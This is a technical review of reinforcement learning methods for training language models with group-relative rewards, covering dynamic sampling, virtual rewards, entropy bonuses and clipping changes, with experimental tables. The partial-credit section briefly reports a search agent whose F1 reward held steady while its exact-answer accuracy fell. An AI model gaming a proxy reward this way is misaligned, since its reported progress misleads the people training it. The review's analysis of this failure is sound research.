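*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the filter and also permanently removes prompts whose past pass rate is at least 90%. Most variants that left out one component of the recipe reached a similar final reward, so the recipe's success is little evidence of the filter's own effect.

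*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) avoids extra generation by repeating groups it has already kept. If 300 of 512 groups are mixed and the trainer processes 64 at a time, it repeats the 20 with the highest pass rates to reach 320, the next multiple of 64. This gives extra weight to the easiest mixed prompts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes changes meant to prevent unanimous groups, rather than discard them, in a training run for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Broader exploration reduced the rate of unanimous groups by 17%, and after all the changes about 5% of groups still had equal rewards.

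### Which prompts remain in the batch

*Reinforce-Ada* argues that DAPO biases training toward medium difficulty because it discards most groups from hard and easy prompts. In a dataset where half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, about 93% of the kept groups of eight would come from the easier half. Ordinary GRPO already has this bias, because its reward gradient comes from the same mixed-reward groups that DAPO keeps, and dynamic sampling doesn't correct it.

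Stricter filters do change the balance. *ReNCE* (2026), which uses a different training objective from GRPO, keeps mixed groups only if at most half of the answers are correct. This worked better than removing only unanimous groups. *ReNCE* also permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 80%. If a trainer applied that rule to single groups of eight, a prompt with a true solve rate of 60% would have an 11% chance of being removed each time it came up.

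Koyluoglu's curriculum, which focuses on prompts of medium difficulty, raised the share of test problems solved in all 16 attempts from 14.2% with random sampling to 15.1%, averaged over ten batch settings. The share solved at least once was 75.0%, against 75.5% for random sampling. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it did not solve a wider range.

On very hard prompts, dynamic sampling can fail almost completely. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trained models on visual Sudoku and examined 1,024 of the hardest puzzles. With groups of eight, DAPO discarded 99.7% of groups because every answer in them was wrong. At that rate, it would have to sample about 330 groups, or 2,700 rollouts, to get one with both right and wrong answers. Larger groups did not solve the problem.

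Discarding unanimous groups also makes a hard prompt look easier than it is. At a true success rate of p = 0.05, mixed groups of eight average 15% correct, so GRPO compares a rare correct answer with a baseline about three times too high. To compensate, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts.

A narrow dataset has the opposite problem once the model masters it. At p = 0.99, filling a batch with 64 mixed groups of eight takes about 830 prompt draws. If the dataset has only 200 prompts, that is about four passes through the data for one update. If the model solves every prompt every time, DAPO's loop never ends. A limit on the number of sampling rounds prevents this, but often leaves the batch incomplete. If each round draws as many prompts as the batch needs, four rounds produce enough mixed groups on average only while the unanimity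 rate is at most 75%.

### Mixed groups that contain only noise

A filter on σ can keep a group whose rewards differ for reasons other than skill. It would keep the all-wrong group from the earlier example, where a length penalty makes the rewards differ. *AdaC-GRPO* avoids this by computing variance from the accuracy reward alone, which has the same effect as DAPO's count of correct answers.

A reward that comes only from the verifier still includes the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the model has mastered a task and the verifier randomly rejects 1% of correct answers. In an ordinary batch of 64 groups of eight, about five groups would be mixed and the other 59 would contribute nothing to the update. Dynamic sampling would keep generating until it had 64 mixed groups, all caused by verifier errors. The whole update would then come from penalizing some correct answers and slightly rewarding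 the other correct answers. On a narrow task, a sharp rise in the number of discarded all-correct groups is therefore a reason to inspect the remaining failures by hand before generating more rollouts.

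## Ways to learn from unanimous groups

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups, even though their rollouts took time to generate. Several methods keep these groups and give every rollout in a group the same nonzero advantage, negative if all the answers are wrong and positive if all are correct. This needs no extra rollouts. But an all-wrong group shows only which answers fail, so how useful the update is depends on where the probability removed from those answers goes.

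### What a uniform push does on average

Suppose every rollout in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −c. The update is then −c times the group's mean score vector. A wrong rollout's score vector averages −∇p/(1 − p), where ∇p is the gradient of the solve rate, so the average update from an all-wrong group is c∇p/(1 − p). Such a group occurs with probability (1 − p)^G. All-wrong groups therefore contribute

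c(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

to the average update for the prompt, as Nie and colleagues prove. By the same steps, an advantage of +c in all-correct groups contributes

c p^(G−1) ∇p

Both terms push toward a higher solve rate, as mixed groups already do. The next table shows the multiple of ∇p that each kind of group contributes when G = 8 and c = 1.

| Solve rate p | Mixed groups under GRPO | All-wrong groups | All-correct groups |
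|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

An advantage of −1 in all-wrong groups strengthens the average update for a very hard prompt by a little over a third. Giving hard prompts more weight would have the same average effect.

The noise is a bigger concern. ∇p equals p times the mean score vector of the correct rollouts, so it shrinks to zero as p does, but the update from a single all-wrong group does not. That update moves the model away from eight particular wrong answers and toward its other possible answers, most of which are also wrong.

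Suppose all score vectors have the same length, those of wrong answers point in unrelated directions, and those of correct answers all point the same way. At p = 0.001, the signal in updates from all-wrong groups matches the accumulated noise only after about 125,000 groups, whatever the value of c. The signal in updates from mixed groups does so after about 140 groups, even though few groups are mixed.

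A language model also uses the same weights for every answer, so making a wrong answer less likely can make a similar correct answer less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that negative advantages in GRPO can make the probability of correct answers rise more slowly or even fall, though they helped on some samples. In a mixed group, the positive advantages of correct rollouts work against this effect, but an all-wrong group has no correct rollouts to provide them.

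### A fixed baseline

The simplest method drops the comparison within the group. Nie and colleagues give every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1:

A = 2r − 1

The average update is then 2∇p for every prompt, which also removes the extra weight GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts. The paper compares this rule with GRPO and with an intermediate rule that gives rollouts in unanimous groups an advantage of only ±1/G, training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps.

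| Advantage rule | Advantage in unanimous groups | G | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 4 | 28.4% |
| Intermediate | ±0.25 | 4 | 45.9% |
| Fixed baseline | ±1 | 4 | 73.8% |
| GRPO | 0 | 8 | 81.7% |
| Fixed baseline | ±1 | 8 | 85.8% |

Each figure averages seven runs, except the last, which averages five. With four rollouts, the worst fixed-baseline run scored 64.6% and the best GRPO run scored 30.6%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

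However, the gap may have little to do with arithmetic, because some answers may have been cut off, as noted earlier. On 200 of the questions, with a 512-token limit, a GRPO checkpoint scored 85.3% and a fixed-baseline checkpoint scored 93.2%, a gap of about 8 points instead of 45. Most of the larger gap probably reflects how quickly each model learned to finish its answer in the required format and within the token limit. A model that already solves most problems can learn this easily, so this is a favourable test of penalizing every failure.

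Nie and colleagues attribute the ranking to how many groups produce a signal. They point out that the intermediate rule scored higher than GRPO even though its average update is smaller at p = 0.25 and G = 4 (1.02∇p against 1.43∇p). But those averages already include the unanimous groups, so the theory doesn't explain why the rule with the smaller average update scored higher. Noise, clipping or the optimizer may be responsible.

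The results also transferred poorly. On MATH-500, three fixed-baseline runs with G = 8 averaged 29.3%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO, and two of the three scored below 24%. A 2-billion-parameter model stayed at 17.4% on GSM8K. The researchers think it almost never solved most of the prompts, and the derivation predicts little signal in that case.

Fixed penalties can also destabilize training. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier scheme that gives wrong answers −1 and correct ones only +0.1. One run collapsed, as the number of fully solved questions fell sharply and wrong answers surged. A smaller penalty made training more stable but reduced exploration.

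### AVSPO's virtual rewards

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), which keeps GRPO's normalization but adds invented, or "virtual", rewards to unanimous groups before computing the mean and σ. Because a virtual reward has no corresponding text, it has no score vector and affects the update only by changing the advantages of the real rollouts.

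Take eight wrong answers and one virtual success with reward v. The mean is v/9, which puts each real reward v/9 below it. The variance is v²/9 − v²/81 = 8v²/81, so σ is v√8/9. Each real answer gets

−(v/9) / (v√8/9) = −1/√8 = −0.35

The size of the virtual reward cancels out, so a virtual success worth 1 has the same effect as one worth 0.1, the highest value AVSPO uses in all-wrong groups. In a real group of nine with one success, the successful answer would get an advantage of +2.83, and the update would move the model toward its text. A virtual success has no text, so that half of the update is missing.

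The number of virtual rewards matters. AVSPO adds them when the Advantage Collapse Rate exceeds a threshold that starts at 0.5. The number added is the group size times the square root of that rate, rounded up, or six to eight for a group of eight at the starting threshold. Their values are evenly spaced. Each answer in an all-wrong group then gets an advantage between −0.73 and −0.81, more than twice the magnitude produced by a single virtual success. Answers in all-correct groups get positive advantages of the same size.

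Because the real answers in a unanimous group all get the same advantage, the pattern of virtual rewards can affect only the size of that advantage. In an ablation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 67.2% on MATH-500 with evenly spaced virtual rewards and 63.5% with virtual rewards all set to 0.5. With eight virtual rewards, the advantage is ±0.81 when they are evenly spaced and ±1 when they are all 0.5. This difference is small for a 3.7-point gap in accuracy, so chance may have contributed.

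### AVSPO's gains and its weak baseline

He et al. trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH problems with groups of eight. Averaged over seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, AVSPO beat GRPO by 3.7 to 6.1 points, which they describe as a gain of 4 to 6.

| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, GRPO | GSM8K, AVSPO | Average gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 41.1 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 4.5 |
| 3B | 66.3 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 4.3 |
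| 3B-Instruct | 76.5 | 68.7 | 75.8 | 3.7 |
| 14B | 89.2 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 4.6 |
| Math-1.5B | 80.2 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 6.1 |
| Math-7B | 86.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 3.7 |

GRPO lowered GSM8K accuracy on all six models, by as much as 30 points, and five of the six also scored lower after AVSPO than before training. Training on competition problems shouldn't make a 14-billion-parameter model this much worse at school arithmetic, so something in the training or scoring probably went wrong. A method that partly offsets such a fault can beat these GRPO runs without beating a well-tuned one.

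AVSPO outperformed GRPO on MATH-500 as well as GSM8K. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 60.8% to 65.0%, while AVSPO raised it to 74.1%. But Nan and colleagues report 76.2% for ordinary GRPO with the same base model, after 20 passes through the MATH training set. The studies scored answers differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that AVSPO's advantage in a short run might shrink with more training.

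The most useful evidence comes from five-run averages with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GRPO scored 58.6% without virtual rewards, 60.8% with them only in all-correct groups, 63.2% with them only in all-wrong groups, and 67.2% with them in both. In this setup, pushing the model away from wrong answers helped more than pushing it toward correct ones.

The reported fall in unanimous groups is harder to interpret. When only all-wrong groups received virtual rewards, the all-wrong share fell from 24.8% to 9.1%, while the all-correct share stayed at about 15%. If the model had learned to solve that many more prompts, the all-correct share would normally have risen. The shares may therefore have been calculated after the virtual rewards made σ positive, in which case adding those rewards would itself cause part of the drop.

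### NGRPO's single virtual success

Nan and colleagues add just one virtual reward of 1, but to mixed groups as well as all-wrong ones. With one correct answer in eight, this lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.47 to 1.76 and each wrong answer's from −0.35 to −0.50 (using the sample standard deviation). The advantages in every group now sum to a negative number. To limit the resulting instability, their method, NGRPO, clips probability ratios at 0.84 for negative advantages and 1.24 for positive ones. It also removes all-correct groups.

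They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. On AIME 2025, their method raised pass@1 from GRPO's 10.0% to 10.9%, and pass@256 from 53.3% to 60.0%, which is two more of the test's 30 problems. The next table uses the area under the pass@k curve, which summarizes the results for k from 1 to 256.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
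| GRPO | 28.3 | 81.0 |
| NGRPO without all-wrong groups | 30.5 | 84.4 |
| Full NGRPO | 31.3 | 86.1 |

All-wrong groups accounted for a quarter of the gain on AIME and a third on AMC. The rest came from changes that also affect mixed groups.

Stronger pushes scored lower on AIME. With four virtual successes instead of one, the score fell to 28.9, almost back to GRPO's level. Four virtual successes give each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of about −0.71, close to AVSPO's usual push. The NGRPO and AVSPO results don't directly contradict each other, because NGRPO's extra virtual successes also distort mixed groups, but the best strength remains unclear.

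### Entropy-weighted advantages in RL-ZVP

A uniform push treats every token alike. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, introduced RL-ZVP, short for reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts, which varies the push by token. If H is the entropy of the model's prediction at a token and H_max is the highest entropy in that rollout, the advantages are

αH in an all-correct group

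−α(H_max − H) in an all-wrong group

with α usually set to 0.1. In a rollout with a maximum entropy of 3, a token with entropy 2 gets +0.2 if the group is all correct and −0.1 if it is all wrong. A token that the model was certain of gets 0 and −0.3. The idea is that high-entropy tokens are often points where the reasoning could branch, so training should reinforce them most after success and penalize them least after failure. Mixed groups keep GRPO's advantages.

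The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The dynamic-sampling runs made as many updates as the others, which required more rollouts.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Rollouts | Qwen3-8B-Base | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 172,000 | 49.9% | 541,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 422,000 | 49.6% | 2,859,000 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 172,000 | 55.1% | 541,000 |

At first, fewer than 5% of the larger model's answers in each batch were correct, so nearly all its early groups contained only wrong answers. RL-ZVP also beat GRPO after training on a different dataset, by about 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one. Le and colleagues report the best checkpoint for several of the benchmarks, which inflates scores for every method.

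Their ablation is the closest test of a flat push in unanimous groups. On three benchmarks, the small model averaged 46.8% with GRPO, 46.9% when unanimous groups got a flat +1 or −1, and 49.9% with the entropy weights. The flat push brought essentially no gain, unlike in the GSM8K experiment. But the entropy weights also make the push in all-correct groups far weaker than 1, because most tokens have low entropy and the weights are multiplied by α = 0.1. Testing a flat push of ±0.1 would show whether the gain came from the weighting or the smaller size.

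The result also depends heavily on α. Average accuracy was 46.8% at α = 0.05, 49.9% at the recommended 0.1, 48.2% at 0.2 and 45.8% at 0.3. The entire gain over GRPO disappeared at 0.05, and accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's at 0.3.

Entropy weights can also introduce a preference that has no necessary connection with correctness. On a prompt the model never solves, giving every token the same advantage produces an average update of zero. The part of RL-ZVP's update that depends on H also averages to zero, because the model's entropy at a token is fixed before it draws the token. But H_max depends on the whole answer, so the average update, ignoring clipping and length normalization, favours wrong answers without any very uncertain token over wrong answers that have one. This preference could contribute to the fall in entropy that Le and colleagues observed during training.

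### How rewarding mastered prompts can narrow the policy

In all-correct groups, the average signal disappears as p approaches 1, again leaving noise. Suppose a model always solves a prompt, using one method in half of its answers and another in the rest. If a group contains five rollouts of the first method and three of the second, ordinary GRPO would leave the probability of each method unchanged, but giving all eight rollouts +c makes the first method more likely. The next group may reverse this, and the average change is zero. But a run of chance differences can carry the model far toward one method. As the other method becomes rare, fewer groups contain the rollouts needed to restore it.

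Yang, Wang and colleagues tested virtual rewards on already-solved maths problems, where this risk is highest. They added virtual rewards of zero to all-correct groups and compared this with adding real text. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Added to all-correct groups | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two virtual zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three virtual zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
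| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Virtual zeros helped the smaller model slightly but hurt the larger, 4-billion-parameter model at every setting tested. Adding eight virtual zeros gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1. At that setting, the larger model's average score was 32.4, compared with 35.8 before training, and it scored 3.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 27.4% under GRPO. These losses fit the narrowing explanation, though benchmark scores alone can't confirm it. AVSPO's small gain from all-correct groups came from a run where only about 15% of groups were all correct, so those updates had less influence.

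### Adding a real answer

The model itself generates the deliberately wrong solutions in the table. Yang, Wang and colleagues add an instruction to the prompt asking for an incorrect solution, and use two such rollouts in each group of eight. With the population standard deviation, the six correct answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73. Unlike a virtual zero, a wrong solution has text, so the update can make the steps that led to the error less likely.

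The quality of that text affects the results. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also makes the rewards differ, but it penalizes the sound reasoning before the answer, and both models scored lower than with GRPO. Full wrong solutions improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.7 points. Because the model writes them under a different prompt, they may contain mistakes it would rarely make otherwise.

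A group whose sampled answers are all wrong can still be used for training if a known correct answer is added to it. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge preferences about emotional content, does this for every all-wrong group, giving the correct output an advantage of +u and each wrong one −u. The positive part of this update doesn't vanish when p is small, because it comes from an actual correct text.

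This amounts to supervised training on the prompts the model fails. It is easy to apply when the full output is short and known, as with a label or the fields of an invoice. If a maths dataset lists only final answers, the developer would need worked solutions from elsewhere.

### When partial credit ranks wrong answers usefully

Partial credit provides more information from the same number of answers. Suppose a model must extract five fields from an invoice and gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right in 3% of attempts, so with a binary reward, 78% of groups of eight have no attempt that earns the reward. If the reward is instead the fraction of correct fields, all eight attempts get the same reward in fewer than one group in 5,000. If the accuracy on each field then rose from 50% to 80%, the model would get all five right in 33% of attempts.

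Partial credit works here because every correct field is a necessary part of a correct answer, and the model can already get each of them right. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, similarly argues that larger groups don't help when the model rarely gets all the required components right at once, so it scores them separately. An answer with good reasoning but the wrong label earns 0.63, which distinguishes it from a bad guess but also makes the final label matter less. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does the same with a checklist, where meeting two of three requirements earns 2/3, and notes that this can reward incomplete answers.

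Partial credit stops helping if the model can't get one component right. If the model never gets the fifth invoice field right, training improves the other four until every rollout earns 0.8. The groups are then unanimous again, and the full solve rate is still zero.

Partial credit can even prevent a model from learning the harder component. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models on prompts with two constraints, giving a reward of 0.5 for each one satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, whereas a binary reward for satisfying both enabled it to learn both. In other cases, the model learned both constraints with partial credit but not with the binary reward. It is therefore worth trying both kinds of reward when one component starts out much easier than the other.

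Overlapping reward components can mislead training in code generation. A program can pass most unit tests by handling simple inputs, yet still need major changes to pass the rest. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a binary reward with the fraction of tests passed, using GRPO and a related method. Pass rates made more groups informative but did not reliably improve final performance. A higher pass rate doesn't consistently lead toward a full solution, and programs that pass different subsets of the tests can pull the update in conflicting directions. *Beyond Binary* (2026) tries to fix this by weighting tests by difficulty, so that many easy tests can't dominate the reward.

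### When partial credit teaches a side skill

A model raises whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise. Verma trained a search agent on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The training reward held steady at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He considers the overlap between the predicted and correct regions of an image a fairly safe reward because it is almost the same as the goal. Credit for intermediate steps is safe only if the verifier can check each step independently.

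In all-wrong groups, keeping partial credit small limits this risk only if the developer also uses a variance floor or stops dividing by σ.

Verma proposes multiplying format rewards by correctness instead of adding them, so that a well-formatted wrong answer gets no reward. But this makes every all-wrong group unanimous again, because each answer scores zero, and the model can't learn from those groups. To keep a signal there, the developer has to reward something that correct answers require and wrong answers can also contain, such as a correct invoice field, and separately track full correctness on held-out prompts.

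## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep samples diverse

Virtual rewards and partial credit work on answers the model has already written. A trainer can also try earlier to keep the answers from becoming alike. This makes sense when the model has put nearly all its probability on one answer, and low entropy is the usual sign of that. But entropy is only loosely connected to reward, so raising it often produces different answers that get the same score from the verifier.

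### Why training lowers entropy

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. An update changes the logits. If Δz is the change in a token's logit and π is its probability, the entropy at that position changes by about

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where the covariance runs over the vocabulary and weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model picks one word with probability 90% and another with 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely word's logit by 0.01 lowers the entropy by 0.002, and raising the unlikely word's logit by the same amount increases it by 0.002.

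Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed this account in 2025. As a model improves, its likely tokens appear mostly in correct answers, which have positive advantages, so the covariance tends to be positive and entropy falls. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal result of learning, though reinforcing a rare correct answer can raise entropy.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) checked the formula in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with six methods. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints and closely matched its size (R² = 0.937). The prediction uses the observed logit changes, so the fit confirms the formula but doesn't explain why the logits changed.

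Their more useful finding concerns wrong answers. Lowering an unlikely word's logit sharpens the distribution just as raising a likely word's does, so penalizing wrong answers can also reduce entropy. Within wrong answers, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 13% within correct ones. (These ranges leave out one method with many tied values and one failed run.)

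### From low entropy to equal rewards

A model that is nearly certain of each decision can produce a group of identical rollouts. If an agent makes ten decisions per rollout and gives its preferred action a probability of 99% each time, the probability that all eight rollouts in a group follow the same path is at least 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. A consistent verifier then gives all eight the same reward. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this bound for models trained on demonstrations.

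Raising entropy doesn't guarantee different rewards within a group, because varied answers can still all fail or all succeed. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments on tool calling, entropy rose from 0.037 to 0.216 and the model solved 48.75% of the test tasks. In their best run, entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 and the model solved 85.00%.

Average entropy also depends on how many answers are correct. In all 12 models that Yu, Li and Wu compared, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. If the averages were 0.6 for wrong answers and 0.3 for correct ones, raising the solve rate from 0.2 to 0.8 would lower overall entropy from 0.54 to 0.36, even though neither average changed.

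Losing diversity can still do harm that single-answer accuracy doesn't show. One of the six methods, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. Its 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on MATH-500, not far below GRPO's 63.8%, but its pass@64 was 85.6%, compared with 92.8% before training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found a similar drop for GRPO. After training on GSM8K, pass@16 and pass@32 were both below the untrained model's in 15 of 18 comparisons. Lower pass@k matters for further training because a group on a hard prompt is useful only if at least one rollout is correct.

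### What an entropy bonus rewards

An entropy bonus adds a term to the training objective:

J = J_GRPO + λ · average of H

Here H = −Σ π log π is the entropy at each token position, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is just as large for useless variety as for useful variety.

An entropy bonus can be larger for nonsense tokens than for a sensible alternative. Suppose a model is certain of the next token and moves 1% of its probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises to 0.056 nats. If it spreads evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size Qwen models use, entropy rises to 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large even though most of those tokens are nonsense. If every position had a 1% chance of a stray token, more than 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one.

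A simplified case shows why λ is hard to set. Suppose an answer is a single token, with a reward of 1 for the correct token and 0 for each of the other 150,000. The distribution that maximizes average reward plus λH gives each token a probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its reward.

| λ | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% |
| 0.06 | 99.1% |
| 0.07 | 91% |
| 0.08 | 64% |
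| 0.10 | 13% |

The bonus has almost no effect at λ = 0.05, but at λ = 0.10 the output is mostly nonsense. The result depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to λ, so with λ = 0.005, the correct choice would also get just 13% probability at a position where it raises the expected reward by 0.05. Many tokens in a long answer affect the reward even less than that, so one coefficient can be too weak at the decisive tokens and too strong everywhere else. Real runs stop long before reaching this optimum, so the table shows how sensitive the optimum is to λ but is not a guide to actual settings.

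### Fixed, adaptive and late bonuses

*RAGEN-2* varied the strength of the entropy bonus in its agent training. Pushing entropy too high made training unstable, and performance collapsed. Changing the bonus also affected how much the reasoning varied for a given prompt more than how much it depended on the prompt, and rarely clearly improved success rates.

An adaptive coefficient can respond when a fixed one becomes too weak or too strong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that adjusts λ to keep entropy above a chosen floor. One of the floors it uses is 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before reinforcement learning. Keeping entropy above its starting level would oppose part of the learning, because entropy normally falls as the share of correct answers rises. Like a fixed coefficient, the adaptive one is also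 the same for every token.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, wait until entropy has collapsed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that reads web pages and images and can take up to 75 turns of tool use. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Track moving averages of entropy and of the answer score, without bonuses or penalties for behaviour.
2. Declare a collapse when entropy has dropped sharply and the score has stayed flat over several consecutive checks.
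3. Restore the weights and the optimizer's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse.
4. Resume with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.0000015, down from 0.000002.

The rollback makes sense because, in a collapsed model, all the samples in most groups may get the same reward. An entropy bonus would then shift probability with little reward signal to guide it. An earlier checkpoint still produces alternatives that the verifier can rank.

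The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers resumed training from step 20 and reported results up to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the validation score rose above that of the original run. But they changed the bonus and the learning rate together, and the final validation allowed 75 turns. The reported agent scored 42.3% with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50, so the extra turns alone could account for several points. Long-MDR also uses leave-one-out advantages without dividing by σ, so the result may not carry over to standard GRPO.

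On a narrow task, falling entropy and a flat score justify a rollback only if the score has levelled off below the target, because both also occur when a model has mastered its prompts.

### Temperature and the upper clipping limit

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the model draws a token. With two tokens to choose from, raising T from 1 to 1.5 increases the less likely one's probability from 1% to 4.5%. If an agent makes ten such choices per rollout, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group follow its preferred path drops from 45% to under 3%.

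Raising the sampling temperature takes effect immediately, without a weight update, so it is an easy test for a model whose output distribution has become too concentrated. But it makes unlikely tokens more common at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. The temperature comparison described earlier showed that a setting that reduces unanimous groups can also lower accuracy. Zhong and colleagues argue that temperature alone is unreliable when the distribution is very concentrated, but their reported comparisons don't vary temperature.

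DAPO instead changes the update by widening the clipping range. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) explains that equal limits on both sides restrict unlikely tokens the most. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to 0.0128 before it is clipped, instead of 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for random rewards and under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Loosening the upper limit therefore weakens one cause of falling entropy.

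Like any clipping change, this has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch. DAPO's own results show a two-point gain, which suggests that the effect is modest even with several updates.

### Clipping by covariance

Cui and colleagues also proposed two methods that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. For each sampled token, both calculate

c = (log π − mean log π)(A − mean A)

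where the means run over all the tokens in the batch. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with c in a high range and removes their gradients. The settings in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) are a range of 1 to 5 and a limit of one token in 5,000. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest c and penalizes any change from the model that wrote the rollouts. That penalty has no gradient until the model has moved, so KL-Cov also needs more than one update per batch. Clip-Cov doesn't.

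The first bracket in the formula can't exceed the average of −log π, which is roughly the entropy, because log π is never above zero. If entropy is 0.3 and the largest advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, the product for a likely token in a correct answer is at most about 0.8, which is below the range. Only an unlikely token in an answer with a below-average advantage can reach 1. At low entropy, Clip-Cov therefore mainly stops training from suppressing unusual tokens in wrong answers. This fits Yu, Li and Wu's finding that a few tokens contribute most of the covariance in wrong answers.

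Their comparison doesn't identify a best method. The averages in the table cover five maths benchmarks.

| Method | 3B average | 3B pass@64 | 7B average | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.1 | 92.8 | 19.5 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 31.7 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 91.2 | 33.4 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 28.6 | none reported |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 35.7 | 94.0 |

In this table, Clip-Cov had the highest average at 3 billion parameters and the lowest of the trained models at 7 billion, while KL-Cov did the reverse. Each row comes from one run per model size, and several of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

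The larger Clip-Cov run also failed soon after the checkpoint in the table. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Answers ran to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. In most updates around that point, the rewards had no variance and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on. Clip-Cov can only remove gradients, so it cannot restart learning once nearly every answer is wrong.

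### Five versions of a search agent

Verma tried most of these methods in turn on a small budget, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching.

| Version | Change | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed with a small coefficient, exploded with a large one |
| 4 | Wider upper clipping limit | Collapsed later |
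| 5 | Clip-Cov and the wider limit, without a bonus | Oscillated, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

The entropy bonus failed in both of the expected ways. The model produced incoherent text when the coefficient was too large. Verma attributes the failures to the pressure toward low entropy changing during training, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 can be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

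The case for version 5 is weaker than the entropy curves suggest. Verma also revised the agent's reward during the series, so the versions differ in more than entropy control. Entropy also stayed up in a separate run without Clip-Cov, although accuracy fluctuated. Between steps 500 and 750, version 5 gained 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 5.6 on another, equivalent to three and two more correct answers on a 36-question test. When Verma retested with 500 questions per set, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Version 5 remained the best of the series, but two later evaluations put its overall accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%.

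### Rewards for diverse answers

A developer can also add diversity to the reward. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, use

R = δ R_acc + (1 − δ) R_div

where R_acc scores correctness, R_div scores the variety of words and structure in the response, and δ sets the balance. They add the second term partly so that groups with equal accuracy rewards still produce an update.

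This has the same flaw as a small length penalty. When every response in a group is wrong, dividing by σ produces a full-size update, here toward more varied prose. R_div also measures variety within each response, so eight copies of one richly worded answer would get the same score.

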